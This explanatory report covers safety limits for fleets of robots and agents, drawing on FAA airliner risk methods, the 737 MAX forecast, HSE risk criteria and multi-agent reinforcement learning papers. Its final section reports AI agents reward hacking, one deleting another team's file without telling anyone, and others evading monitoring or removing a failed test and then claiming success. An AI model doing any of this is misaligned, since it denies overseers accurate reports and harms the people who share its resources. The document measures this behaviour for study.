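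For robotaxis, the early data contain very few of the relevant encounters. If robotaxis make up 1% of traffic and cars meet at random, only one encounter in 10,000 is between two robotaxis. At 30% of traffic it is nine in 100, or 900 times the share. A flaw that appears only when two robotaxis each wait for the other could therefore be almost invisible in a pilot programme and common a few years later. (Robotaxis cluster in the same busy districts, so they will meet somewhat more often than this.)

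Congestion can get worse suddenly. In the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals, a robot takes an average of 60 / (100 − a) minutes to get through a crossing that can handle 100 robots an hour, where a is the number arriving per hour. That is 1.2 minutes with 50 arrivals, 3 minutes with 80 and 12 minutes with 95. If the crossing is also an escape route, the last few robots added to the fleet create most of the danger without breaking any rule.

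A response that is safe for one agent can cause harm when several agents make it at once. Many robots stop when they detect a fault, which is usually the right choice for a single machine. Suppose a road has two lanes in one direction, and a stopped robotaxi blocks each lane 1% of the time. Both lanes are blocked 0.01% of the time if the stops are independent, but 1% of the time if a shared cause always stops both robotaxis together, so an ambulance is 100 times as likely to find the road closed. A safety record that counts only crashes would not include the blockages in either case.

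### How aviation combines two limits

When a fault turns up in airliners already in service, the FAA has to decide whether to order a repair and how soon. It estimates the danger with the method in its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. The current draft of the handbook would replace an edition from 2011. The FAA released the draft for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts.

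The method uses two main figures. *Fleet risk* is the number of deaths to expect from the fault over the remaining life of all affected airplanes. *Individual risk* is the chance per flight hour that the fault kills a given person on board. For a fault with a constant rate, the formulas are

fleet risk = F × H × C × R × N

individual risk = F × C × R

F is how often the fault occurs per flight hour, and H is the fleet's remaining flight hours. C is the chance that the fault leads to an accident, R is the share of people on board who die in such an accident, and N is the number on board. (The handbook splits H into the number of airplanes, their daily use and the time remaining.)

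A fault counts as a likely safety issue if its fleet risk exceeds 3 deaths or its individual risk exceeds 1 in 10 million per flight hour. For airplanes with fewer than 150 people on board, the fleet risk guideline is 0.02 "weighted events" instead of 3 deaths. Each accident is weighted by R, the share of people on board who die, so an accident that kills half of them counts as 0.5.

A fault can meet either guideline and still exceed the other. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 airplanes, each carrying 200 people and flying 3,000 hours a year for another 25 years, and the individual risk is 1 in 200 million per flight hour. That risk is a twentieth of the individual guideline. But the fleet will fly 75 million hours, so the expected number of deaths is 75, which is 25 times the fleet guideline.

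Now suppose another fault affects five old airplanes with 100 people on board, which will fly only 7,000 more hours between them. The individual risk is 4 in 10 million per flight hour, four times the guideline. The fleet risk is 0.0028 weighted events, well below 0.02, because so few flight hours remain. National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, says the individual figure is meant to keep passengers on a small fleet from facing a risk that nobody would accept on a large one.

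For big airliners, the fleet guideline is usually stricter than the individual guideline. With 200 people on board, the two are equally strict at 150,000 remaining flight hours, or what 50 airplanes fly in a year. In the fleet of 1,000, the fleet guideline requires an individual risk of about 1 in 5 billion per flight hour, which is 500 times stricter than the individual guideline. A regulator who wanted to protect the public using only a limit for each airplane would therefore have to know how many airplanes the manufacturer would sell.

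When a fault affects several *sub-fleets*, such as passenger and cargo versions of the same airplane, the FAA usually adds up their fleet risks, but for individual risk it takes the highest value in any sub-fleet. It restricts this worst case to conditions that analysts can expect to occur together on at least ten future flights, and the draft advises against using the worst combination that anyone can imagine. This seems a reasonable way to keep the maximum from growing more extreme as the fleet makes more flights.

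Two more guidelines apply while airlines wait for a repair. The expected number of deaths in that time should stay below 3, or below 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic crash of a passenger airliner. An individual risk above 1 in a million per flight hour calls for urgent action, and passenger airplanes shouldn't fly if that risk is above 1 in 100,000.

These numbers are not binding. The FAA's draft policy *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, which accompanies the handbook, treats the calculation as one of several factors in a decision. The guidelines also cover only one fault at a time. Twenty unrelated faults with 2.9 expected deaths each would all pass the fleet guideline, although they add up to 58 expected deaths.

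### Fifteen crashes forecast for the 737 MAX

The best-known use of TARAM followed the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018. The airplane had flight-control software called MCAS, which could repeatedly push the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. FlightGlobal reports that on 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover, but the order did not mention MCAS. The FAA completed its risk analysis on 3 December.

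According to the House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, the FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet if the software was not changed. The forecast assumed 4,800 airplanes and 30 years, and it accounted for the new instructions to pilots. The 2011 handbook, then in force, had a fleet guideline of 0.02 weighted events. The FAA assumed that everyone on board would die in each crash, so each crash counted as one weighted event and the forecast was at least 750 times the guideline.

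With only a limit on individual risk, the FAA might not have noticed the problem. If all 4,800 airplanes had flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15 crashes would come to about 1 per 29 million flight hours, roughly a third of the individual guideline of 1 in 10 million. If the fleet had averaged only half that size because Boeing delivered the airplanes gradually, the risk would have been 1 in 14 million, still within the guideline. The risk to an average passenger looked acceptable by the FAA's own standards, even though the total risk for the fleet was far outside them.

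The FAA let the airplanes keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. Relatively few airplanes would fly before then. If we spread the 15 crashes evenly over 4,800 airplanes and 30 years, we would expect 0.027 crashes, or about five deaths, in eight months from a fleet of 387 (its size in March 2019). That is above the guideline of 3 deaths for a repair period, but far below 2,900. This rough estimate isn't the FAA's own, but it shows how a forecast of 15 crashes could lead to a decision not to ground the airplane.

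On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people. By the same rough method, the chance of another crash between the analysis and that date was about 1%, or 2% with the smaller average fleet. It is much more likely that the forecast was too low than that the FAA was very unlucky.

The weakest input was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The House Transportation Committee considered this far too optimistic, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose the airplane. Boeing had recorded the test in 2012, and the committee found no evidence that the company had shared it with the FAA. The forecast is proportional to the assumed failure rate, so assuming that ten crews in 100 would fail would have raised it to 150 crashes.

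The fix also took longer than expected. FlightGlobal reported in December 2019 that Boeing was still working toward FAA approval of the new software. If the airplanes had kept flying, each month of delay would have added to the risk.

The FAA and Boeing have defended their decisions. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told Congress that the agency had believed its emergency order was enough, according to Aerospace America. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own risk analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. If they did follow it, that helps to defend the people involved, but it also suggests the process was flawed.

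The National Academies' 2022 review found that the FAA's guidance called for comparing only a single best estimate with the guidelines, without fully considering how wrong that estimate might be. If the analysts had been 90% confident that one crew in 100 would fail but had thought there was a 10% chance that the true figure was 50 in 100, the average would have been 5.9 in 100, and they would have forecast 88 crashes instead of 15.

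An error of this kind affects the whole fleet. Each 737 MAX crash required a separate sensor fault, so the airplanes didn't all fail together as they would in the beta-factor model. But every airplane had the same software and relied on the same wrong assumption about pilots, so a larger fleet didn't average out the mistake. Robots with identical software have the same problem. Their failures may look independent from day to day even though one unknown flaw determines the failure rate for all of them.

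The new draft handbook recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values for uncertain inputs, particularly those that depend on human reliability. It advises against setting all inputs to their high values at once, and against deliberately cautious estimates, because both could divert resources from more serious faults. This approach would probably have helped in 2018, when varying the pilot assumption alone would have changed the risk estimate. But the handbook falls short of the full treatment of uncertainty that the National Academies recommended. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the reviewers, so they couldn't examine the case that had prompted their review.

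### Fifty deaths in one accident

Fleet risk, as the FAA defines it, is the same for 100 accidents that kill one person each as for one accident that kills 100. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses a separate criterion for large accidents.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets limits for one person's annual risk of death from work activities. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An HSE web page dated July 2024 presents the document as HSE's approach to decisions.

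For a major industrial site, HSE also considers an accident with 50 or more deaths intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. A site can exceed this limit even if everyone nearby is well within the individual limit. Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying in an explosion there, a fifth of the individual limit. If each explosion would kill 50 of them, explosions must happen once every 2,500 years on average, which is twice the tolerable frequency.

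The same test distinguishes the two fleets of 1,000 agents from the start of this section, which have the same expected number of failures. Suppose each serious failure has a 10% chance of killing one person. Both fleets would cause an average of about 3.7 deaths a year. In a city of a million people, that is an average individual risk of 1 in 270,000 a year, far below the limit for the public. If failures were independent, 50 deaths in one day would practically never happen. With one shared fault, about 100 people would die on a single day every 27 years, roughly 180 times the frequency that HSE tolerates for such an accident.

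HSE based the limit on a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE didn't write the criterion for robots, and it warns that the number may not suit other kinds of risk. To set limits for other numbers of deaths, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of sites with major accident hazards, assumes that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. An accident with 500 or more deaths would then be tolerable only once in 50,000 years.

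According to HSE, the individual limits rarely decide a case because most British industries do much better than the limits require and public concern often matters more. The criterion for large accidents was weaker than it looks. According to the withdrawn guide, HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, but only to encourage companies to make inexpensive improvements voluntarily. A second limit therefore protects the public only if the regulator is prepared to act against a company that meets the first limit but breaks the second.

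### One failure rate for each safety function

Safety standards for industrial robots set numerical targets for each *safety function* of a single machine, such as stopping when a person comes too close. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for safety-related controls of machinery, defines five *performance levels*, from a to e. In its 2023 edition, level d means an average of one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours, and level e means one every 10 million to 100 million hours. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), and ISO 3691-4, the 2023 standard for driverless industrial trucks, use these levels for individual safety functions.

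A dangerous failure in this sense is one that stops the safety function from working. It hurts someone only if they need the protection before anyone notices the fault.

At the highest failure rate that level d allows, a robot running around the clock has a dangerous failure of a given function about once in 114 years. A fleet of 1,000 such robots has almost nine a year, or about 44 if each robot has five functions at that level. Every robot still meets its target. Whoever installs the robots has to assess the hazards of the whole installation, but the required failure rate for each function doesn't get stricter as the fleet grows.

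This makes sense for a worker who deals with one robot. ISO 13849-1 suggests choosing the level by how severe an injury could be, how often a person is exposed and whether they could avoid the danger. But for a worker who shares a hall with 50 robots, the individual risk is the total from all 50.

The standard does require protection against shared faults, but mainly between the duplicate circuits of one safety function. If a robot has two circuits that can stop it, a single power surge shouldn't disable both. The failure rate covers only random hardware failures. The standard sets no such rate for software errors, which developers have to control through careful design and testing. The calculation therefore leaves out an error in the code of 1,000 identical robots, although this is probably the most likely way for them all to fail together.

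Operators can add their own limit for the whole fleet. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 robots around the clock and wants fewer than one dangerous failure of a given function a year across the fleet. Each robot then needs a failure rate below about 1.1 in 10 million per hour, which level e guarantees but level d alone doesn't. With 10,000 robots, the rate must be below about 1.1 in 100 million per hour. That is close to the bottom of level e's range, so meeting level e, the strictest in the standard, would not guarantee it.

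## What changes when learning agents share one safety limit or each have their own?

Under a shared limit, one agent can cause more harm as long as the others cause less, so the team has more freedom in how it does its job. Separate limits reduce that freedom but stop one agent from using up most of the allowance. Developers who train robots by reinforcement learning can build either limit into the training, in which case the choice affects what the agents learn to do as well as whether they pass a check afterwards.

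### A price on harm

In *constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning*, agents receive a *reward* for progress on a task and a *cost* for harm, for example 1 for every collision. They are trained to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost at or below a *cost limit*. The usual mathematical model is a *constrained Markov game*. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and these actions and the current situation determine the rewards, the costs and the probability of each possible next situation.

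Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give every agent its own limit. If cᵢ(t) is agent i's cost at step t and dᵢ is its limit, the condition is

E[Σₜ γᵗcᵢ(t)] ≤ dᵢ for every agent i

E is the average over many runs, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight. (The invented examples below leave out the discount.) An agent's cost at each step depends on its own action and the current situation, but other agents can raise its later costs by changing that situation. For example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at that moment, but the disrupted traffic can soon endanger other cars.

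Many methods enforce a limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as a price on cost. Training maximises

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and adjusts the price as it goes along. With a limit of 5, a measured cost of 7 and a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If the cost falls below the limit, the price falls too, but never below zero. Separate limits need a price for each agent, while a team limit needs only one.

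A penalty that is too high can be as bad as no penalty. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, tested this in the computer game StarCraft, in eight-against-eight battles. The limit was zero soldiers lost, and survivors also counted as lost if the enemy wasn't defeated. With no penalty for losses, the team averaged 5.28 losses and won 63% of its battles. With a penalty that adjusted during training, average losses fell to 2.05 and the team won 95%. With a fixed penalty about nine times as high, the soldiers avoided combat and won no battles, so all eight counted as lost.

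### Nine agents at 2 and one at 32

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *DeCOM*, set a team limit on the mean of the agents' costs. With Jᵢ for the expected total cost of agent i, their condition is

(J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n ≤ d

Suppose ten agents share a limit of 5 on their mean cost. If nine have a cost of 2 and one has a cost of 32, the mean is exactly 5 and the team passes. One agent could have a cost as high as 50 if the others had none.

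Conversely, if all ten agents have a cost of 4.9, each meets an individual limit of 5, but their total of 49 exceeds a team limit of 40.

| Costs of the ten agents | Each at most 5 | Mean at most 5 | Sum at most 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 2, one at 32 | fails | passes (5.0) | fails (50) |
| Nine at 2, one at 20 | fails | passes (3.8) | passes (38) |
| All at 4.9 | passes | passes (4.9) | fails (49) |
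| All at 4 | passes | passes (4.0) | passes (40) |

If every agent meets a limit of 5, the team's mean can't exceed 5. So any behaviour that meets the separate limits also meets a team-mean limit of 5, and the best possible reward under the team limit is at least as high as under the separate limits.

A team's total performance can be much higher under a shared limit when some agents lose less than others by avoiding harm. Suppose two delivery robots each have eight near misses a day. The robot in a quiet storeroom loses one delivery for each near miss it avoids, and the robot in a crowded packing hall loses ten. With a limit of five near misses for each robot, each has to avoid three, at a total loss of 33 deliveries. With a team limit of ten, the storeroom robot can avoid six and the packing-hall robot none, for a loss of only six deliveries. The total number of near misses is ten either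 way, but the people in the packing hall have eight a day under the team limit instead of five.

Developers can limit unevenness directly by treating it as another cost. Yang and colleagues included unfairness among the costs in their experiments, which went up to 500 agents in a simulation based on about a million ride-hailing orders from Chengdu. They were concerned with the gap between drivers' incomes, but the same idea would work for collisions. An operator could limit both the mean cost and how far any robot's cost may exceed that mean.

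In this method, each agent chooses its action in two steps. It first proposes an action that should earn a high reward and shares the proposal with nearby agents. It then adjusts the action to bring the team's safety cost down to its limit.

CA-MAMBA, Shmueli and Shperberg's method, also limits the team's mean cost, but it trains the agents mostly inside a learned simulator, so they need much less interaction with the actual environment. With the same budget of 100,000 game steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both older methods on 23 of 24 combinations of map and limit. But it met only five of the 12 limits above zero, and no method met a limit of zero. The simulator also underestimated the actual cost in 17 of 18 runs, often by about a third, so the method sets its penalty on cost using actual episodes rather than simulated ones.

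These experiments can't show whether a team limit spreads harm unevenly, because every agent receives the same cost even when only one soldier dies.

An average over training runs can hide a failure. In one task, two agents jointly controlled a simulated four-legged robot, with a limit of 25 on the cost of moving too fast. Over three training runs, the cost had a mean of 17.4 and a standard deviation of 15.1, which the paper counts as within the limit. But at least one run must have broken the limit, because the highest of three numbers is always at least the mean plus 1/√3 of the standard deviation, which is 26.1 here.

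### The worst moment is not the worst agent

Some methods limit both the *average cost* and the *peak cost*. In this literature, "peak" refers to the worst moment in time and not to the worst agent. Hassan, Wadith and colleagues (2023), in *DePAint*, give every agent both kinds of limit. Written as costs, the peak limit is

cᵢ(t) ≤ kᵢ for every agent i and every step t

DePAint gives the example of delivery drones over a city. A drone has to obey strict speed and height limits at every moment while it lands at a hospital, but its energy use only has to be acceptable on average. CMIX, an earlier method, also combines peak and average limits, but it trains the agents centrally. In DePAint, each agent learns by exchanging information with its neighbours and keeps its own rewards and limits private.

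DePAint adds a large penalty to the ordinary cost whenever an agent breaks its peak limit, so that it only has to enforce the average limit. The penalty should be so large that any peak violation also breaks the average limit. This works if the violation is certain to happen, but a rare violation can pass because the average covers many runs. Suppose an agent has an average cost of 9, a limit of 10 and a penalty of 20. If it breaks the peak limit once in 4% of runs, its average cost rises by only 0.8, to 9.8, and it still passes. A larger penalty reduces how often an agent can break the peak limit and still pass, but doesn't bring it to zero.

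Separate average limits can still hide an agent's bad runs. An agent with a cost of 0 in 95% of runs and 100 in the other 5% has an expected cost of 5, so it meets a limit of 5. The separate limit prevents other agents' good runs from offsetting this agent's bad ones, but its own good runs still offset them. To prevent that, developers need a peak limit that holds at every step or an objective based on the tail average.

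### Team limits in a test with rovers

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of limit in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*. They trained teams with a shared limit and teams with separate limits, setting each agent's limit to the team limit divided by the number of agents. They ran every method ten times.

In the main task, six to ten simulated rovers explore an area and try not to collide. They earn a reward for a point of interest only if enough rovers, three or four in this comparison, observe it at the same time. A strict collision limit can teach agents to stay still, so the method also gives them a bonus for reaching situations they haven't seen before.

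Teams of rovers with a shared safety limit and teams with a separate limit for each rover both earned about as much reward as teams with no limit, at about half the safety cost. As the number of rovers grew, teams with a shared limit earned more than teams with separate limits, including in the hardest setting, which had ten rovers and needed four at each point.

The advantage of a shared limit was smaller in three other tasks, in which three cooperating agents faced an opponent. Aydeniz and colleagues found no significant difference between shared and separate limits in two of these tasks. In the third, both versions reached a similar reward, but the teams with a shared limit learned faster.

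We would expect shared limits to do somewhat better even if nothing else changed, because equal separate limits are stricter. But in the experiment, agents with separate limits also each estimated their future cost from their own local information, while teams with a shared limit used one estimate based on information from all agents. Part of the gain may therefore come from better information. A fairer test would give both versions the same information and change only the limit.

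The paper's formulas also don't quite match its settings. With a cost of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, the total could never exceed 10, yet the team limits in the rover task range from 20 to 75. The program probably adds up collisions in some other way. The counting method matters for the comparison because a collision between two rovers might count once for the team but once for each rover under separate limits. If so, dividing the team limit equally would make the separate limits twice as strict as they look.

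The results give the average reward and average cost but not each rover's cost, so they can't show whether the extra reward came with a few rovers having most of the collisions. Reporting each rover's cost in each of the ten runs would show this, and any program that enforces separate limits already has to record those costs.

### Which robot pushed the package into the obstacle?

Some harm is hard to attribute to a single agent. If three robots carry a package together and it hits an obstacle, the record shows one collision but not how much each robot contributed to it. A shared limit for the team seems natural here, but it makes learning harder. If all three robots receive the same penalty, it discourages correct steering as much as the steering that caused the collision.

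*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) keeps the team limit but divides the penalty over the course of a run. The total penalty equals the run's worst violation, such as the greatest overlap between the package and an obstacle. The method penalizes the team only when the violation exceeds the worst so far. If the overlap reaches 10 cm, falls and then reaches 30 cm, the penalties are 10 and then 20, which add up to the worst value of 30.

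The next step is to work out how strongly each robot's action affects the violation over the whole run. For this, the method differentiates through a simulation: it calculates how much the violation would change if the robot had acted slightly differently. If zᵢ is the size of this effect for robot i and Δ is the new charge, the robot's penalty is

n × Δ × zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Suppose three robots have effects of 6, 3 and 1, and the shared penalty is 20 each. The method changes their penalties to 36, 18 and 6. The mean is still 20, so only the division of the penalty among the robots changes. The weight on cost still depends on the total, and no robot has its own limit.

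The method measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction, so a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can still receive a large share of the penalty. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They tested the method in a simulation where three robots push a package past one to three obstacles. The table compares it with MAPPO-Lagrangian, a method by Gu and colleagues that penalizes cost without dividing the penalty this way. The figures are averages over six training runs, each with 500 test runs.

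| Obstacles | No collision, MAPPO-Lagrangian | No collision, SafeDiSTL | Goal reached without collision, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Goal reached without collision, SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 82.0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 55.4% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 21.2% | 17.4% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

Dividing the penalty clearly helped with one or two obstacles. With three, the robots avoided collisions slightly less often than with the older method, but results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance. Even in the easiest setting, the package hit the obstacle in 18% of runs, so a method can do best in a comparison of "safe" learning methods and still be far too dangerous for a warehouse.

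In a second task, four agents had to pass through narrow gaps while staying close enough to communicate. With SafeDiSTL, all four reached the goal without losing contact in 44% of runs, the highest rate of the four methods. They stayed in contact for the whole run, whether or not they reached the goal, in 55% of runs, compared with 57% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

SafeDiSTL did best at controlling traffic into a city centre, where six agents each decide how many vehicles to let in from their own district. The limit of about 8,800 vehicles applies to the centre as a whole, because congestion depends on the total from all districts. Vehicles completed 71% as many trips with SafeDiSTL as with no limit, compared with 48% and 42% for the two older methods. All three methods almost eliminated the time above the limit.

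### A limit for every agent at every moment

Other researchers try to rule out collisions completely instead of keeping their average cost low. They use a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive while an agent is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The agent may choose only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the agent gets to danger, the more slowly it may approach. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and α is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away. At the wall, it must not move any closer.

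Real robots can't change speed instantly, so the function can't rely on distance alone. A fast robot two metres from a wall may already be unable to stop before hitting it. The function must also account for speed, braking power and the movements of other robots, which makes it very hard to write by hand for a large fleet.

In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) therefore train two neural networks together, one to approximate the function and one to steer the agents. Each agent's value of h depends only on the agents and obstacles within its sensor range. The condition has to hold for every agent separately at every moment, so one agent's large safety margin can't make up for another's collision.

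*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) proves that a function with the right properties prevents collisions among a fixed number of agents. A later version extends the proof to a fleet of any size. This matters because the developers train with eight agents and then use the same networks for more than a thousand.

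The proof requires all agents to start in a state that the function classifies as safe and to obey the condition from then on. The model of how they move must be accurate, and their sensors must reach far enough that a safe action still exists when an obstacle comes into view. Above all, the function must be correct in every possible situation, while training can check it only in a sample of them. Zhang and colleagues say that proving their trained networks correct in every situation is difficult, if not impossible. Their proof therefore applies to an ideal function, so collisions in their experiments don't contradict it.

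### How many agents does a 99% safety rate leave in collision?

The barrier condition applies to each agent, but the published result is an average over the fleet. Zhang and colleagues define the *safety rate* as the share of agents that never collide with another agent or an obstacle during a run. They average this rate over 96 runs, with 32 random starts for each of three trained controllers. An agent that collides ten times counts the same as one that collides once. Agents keep moving after a collision, so the tests don't include pile-ups behind a crashed robot.

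The same rate means very different numbers of collisions in small and large fleets:

| Agents in the fleet | In collision per run at 99% | At 98% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 256 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 51 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 20 | 205 |

If every collision involves two agents, a 99% safety rate means about one collision every 25 runs for a fleet of eight, and about five collisions per run for a fleet of 1,024. If the collisions are also independent, 96% of the small fleet's runs have no collisions, compared with 0.6% of the large fleet's. The large fleet would need a safety rate of about 99.99% for 95% of its runs to have no collisions.

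As with shared faults, the same 99% could also come from every agent colliding in one run out of 100. Researchers could tell these cases apart by using the same data to calculate the share of runs without any collision.

Zhang and colleagues tested fleets of eight to 1,024 agents with five models of movement, from simple points to realistic small drones. They report a safety rate of over 80% with more than 1,000 agents. At exactly 80%, about 205 of 1,024 agents would collide in each run. In other tests, with up to 128 obstacles, more than 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision, so at most about 20 collided or failed to arrive.

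Agents did surprisingly well among obstacles, but those tests had much more space. In the flat version, 1,024 agents shared an area 32 units wide, or one agent per square unit. In the corresponding test without obstacles, the area was only eight units wide, so there were 16 agents per square unit and their bodies covered about an eighth of the floor. The area in the tests without obstacles stayed the same size as agents were added, so the safety rate fell because of crowding as well as the number of agents.

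Space also helps to explain why the two papers report such different success rates. Zhang, Garg and Fan reported that over 50% of agents succeeded with their original method in fleets of more than 1,000. In the later paper, the same method succeeds less than 10% of the time in the more complex settings. The later tests used smaller areas and more realistic drones, and they left out a step in which agents corrected their actions by communicating. A safety rate for 1,000 robots is hard to interpret without knowing how large the area is and how the robots move.

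### Avoiding collisions by not arriving

An agent can get a perfect safety rate by standing still, so Zhang and colleagues also report the *reaching rate*, the share of agents that arrive at their goals, and the *success rate*, the share that arrive without colliding.

Their comparison includes a barrier method that other researchers designed by hand for agents with limited acceleration. Its safety rate was close to 100%, higher than many learned methods achieved, but few agents reached their goals. When the method finds no action that satisfies all its conditions, the agent brakes as hard as it can. The method also has a safety proof, but only for one simple model of movement. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the few remaining collisions happened because the simulation moves in small time steps, whereas the proof assumes continuous control.

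With the best competing method based on rewards, nearly all agents reached their goals even in crowded areas, but the safety rate fell sharply. GCBF+ was safer, but more of its agents blocked each other as the area filled up. In one test with 1,024 agents, about 90% arrived within ten times the number of steps they would have needed without avoiding collisions. As with blocked roads, a collision count would not include such delays.

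Constrained reinforcement learning also has proofs, but their guarantees are weaker. Gu and colleagues prove that an ideal form of their other method, MACPO, keeps every agent's expected cost within its limit after each training update. The proof assumes that the starting policy already meets the limits, that each update is very small, and that calculations are exact for every possible situation. The practical version relies on samples and approximations. In the package task with one obstacle, robots that Zheng and colleagues trained with MACPO avoided a collision in only 9% of runs and never reached the goal. This result is consistent with the theorem, which covers only average cost under ideal conditions and so doesn't guarantee that robots trained with the practical version will avoid collisions.

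Tests with physical robots give some evidence of safety that doesn't depend on a proof. Zhang and colleagues had six small drones swap places in 32 trials and saw no collisions. By the rule for clean records, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 9% per trial. The result is encouraging for six drones in a laboratory, but the test is much too small to show that a fleet of a thousand would be safe.

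## How should test results be combined for AI agents that run in large numbers?

A company can run thousands of copies of the same AI agent every day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing may still happen every week. How well a test result predicts the number of failures depends on what it averages. It may be an average over repeated runs, over *scenarios* (each with its own task and setting), over the agents in a team, or over several benchmarks. As with Waymo's cities, if the mix tested differs from what an operator's agents encounter, the average can be far from the failure rate that operator will see.

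### Twenty-five scenarios with equal weight

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI safety tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to pass a check instead of doing the job properly. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

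The average gives every scenario the same weight, so different patterns can produce the same figure. GPT-6.2 Astra's mean of 0.8% could come from cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or from cheating in 0.8% of runs in all 25. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a mean of 4.1%, which is high enough that it could have cheated in every run of one scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, because cheating in every run of 15 scenarios would give a mean of only 60%.

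Results for each scenario would show which pattern is right. Gray Swan's front page gives a single average for each model. Faisal reports that the company also publishes data for each model in each test environment, but the 25 scenarios share only 11 environments, so one figure may combine a bad scenario with harmless ones. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. That is a good reason, but the secrecy makes it harder for customers to judge which scenarios resemble their own work.

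The averages are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An operator with 1,000 similar runs could therefore expect between 12 and 78 cases of cheating.

### Eight cases of cheating in a thousand runs

At 0.8% per run, an operator can expect about eight cases of cheating in 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is

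1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%

At the best rate on the tracker, about 0.8%, 87 runs are enough to make at least one case of cheating more likely than not. Keeping the chance of any cheating in 1,000 runs below 1% would take a rate of about 1 in 100,000, as with the daily limit for 1,000 agents above. That is 800 times lower than the tracker's best result. By the 3 / h rule for clean records, demonstrating such a rate would take about 300,000 runs without any cheating.

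The forecast of eight cases assumes that the operator's mix of tasks matches the test's. If it doesn't, the scenarios need reweighting, as the human crash rates did for Waymo's cities. If all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating comes from one scenario, an operator whose 1,000 runs all resemble that scenario can expect about 200 cases, and an operator who never uses the agent for such work can expect none.

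Designers of these tests often give the agent an opportunity to cheat, since they would learn little otherwise. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent used one. Such a test measures how often an agent cheats when it has the chance. If only one everyday task in 100 offered a comparable shortcut, a rate of 0.8% in the test would become one case in 12,500 runs. The average doesn't account for how often such opportunities arise at work, and even the tasks that Gray Swan calls "ordinary" can include an unusual opportunity.

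Rates in everyday use may not always be lower, though. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% included a severe case of overstating success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring, or roughly 170 sessions for each. One agent removed a test that it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. The sessions predate GPT-6.2 Astra and the definitions differ from Gray Swan's, so comparing the 2% with the 0.8% doesn't show that real use is worse than testing. But the sessions do show that misbehaviour in normal work can be common enough to matter in a large fleet.

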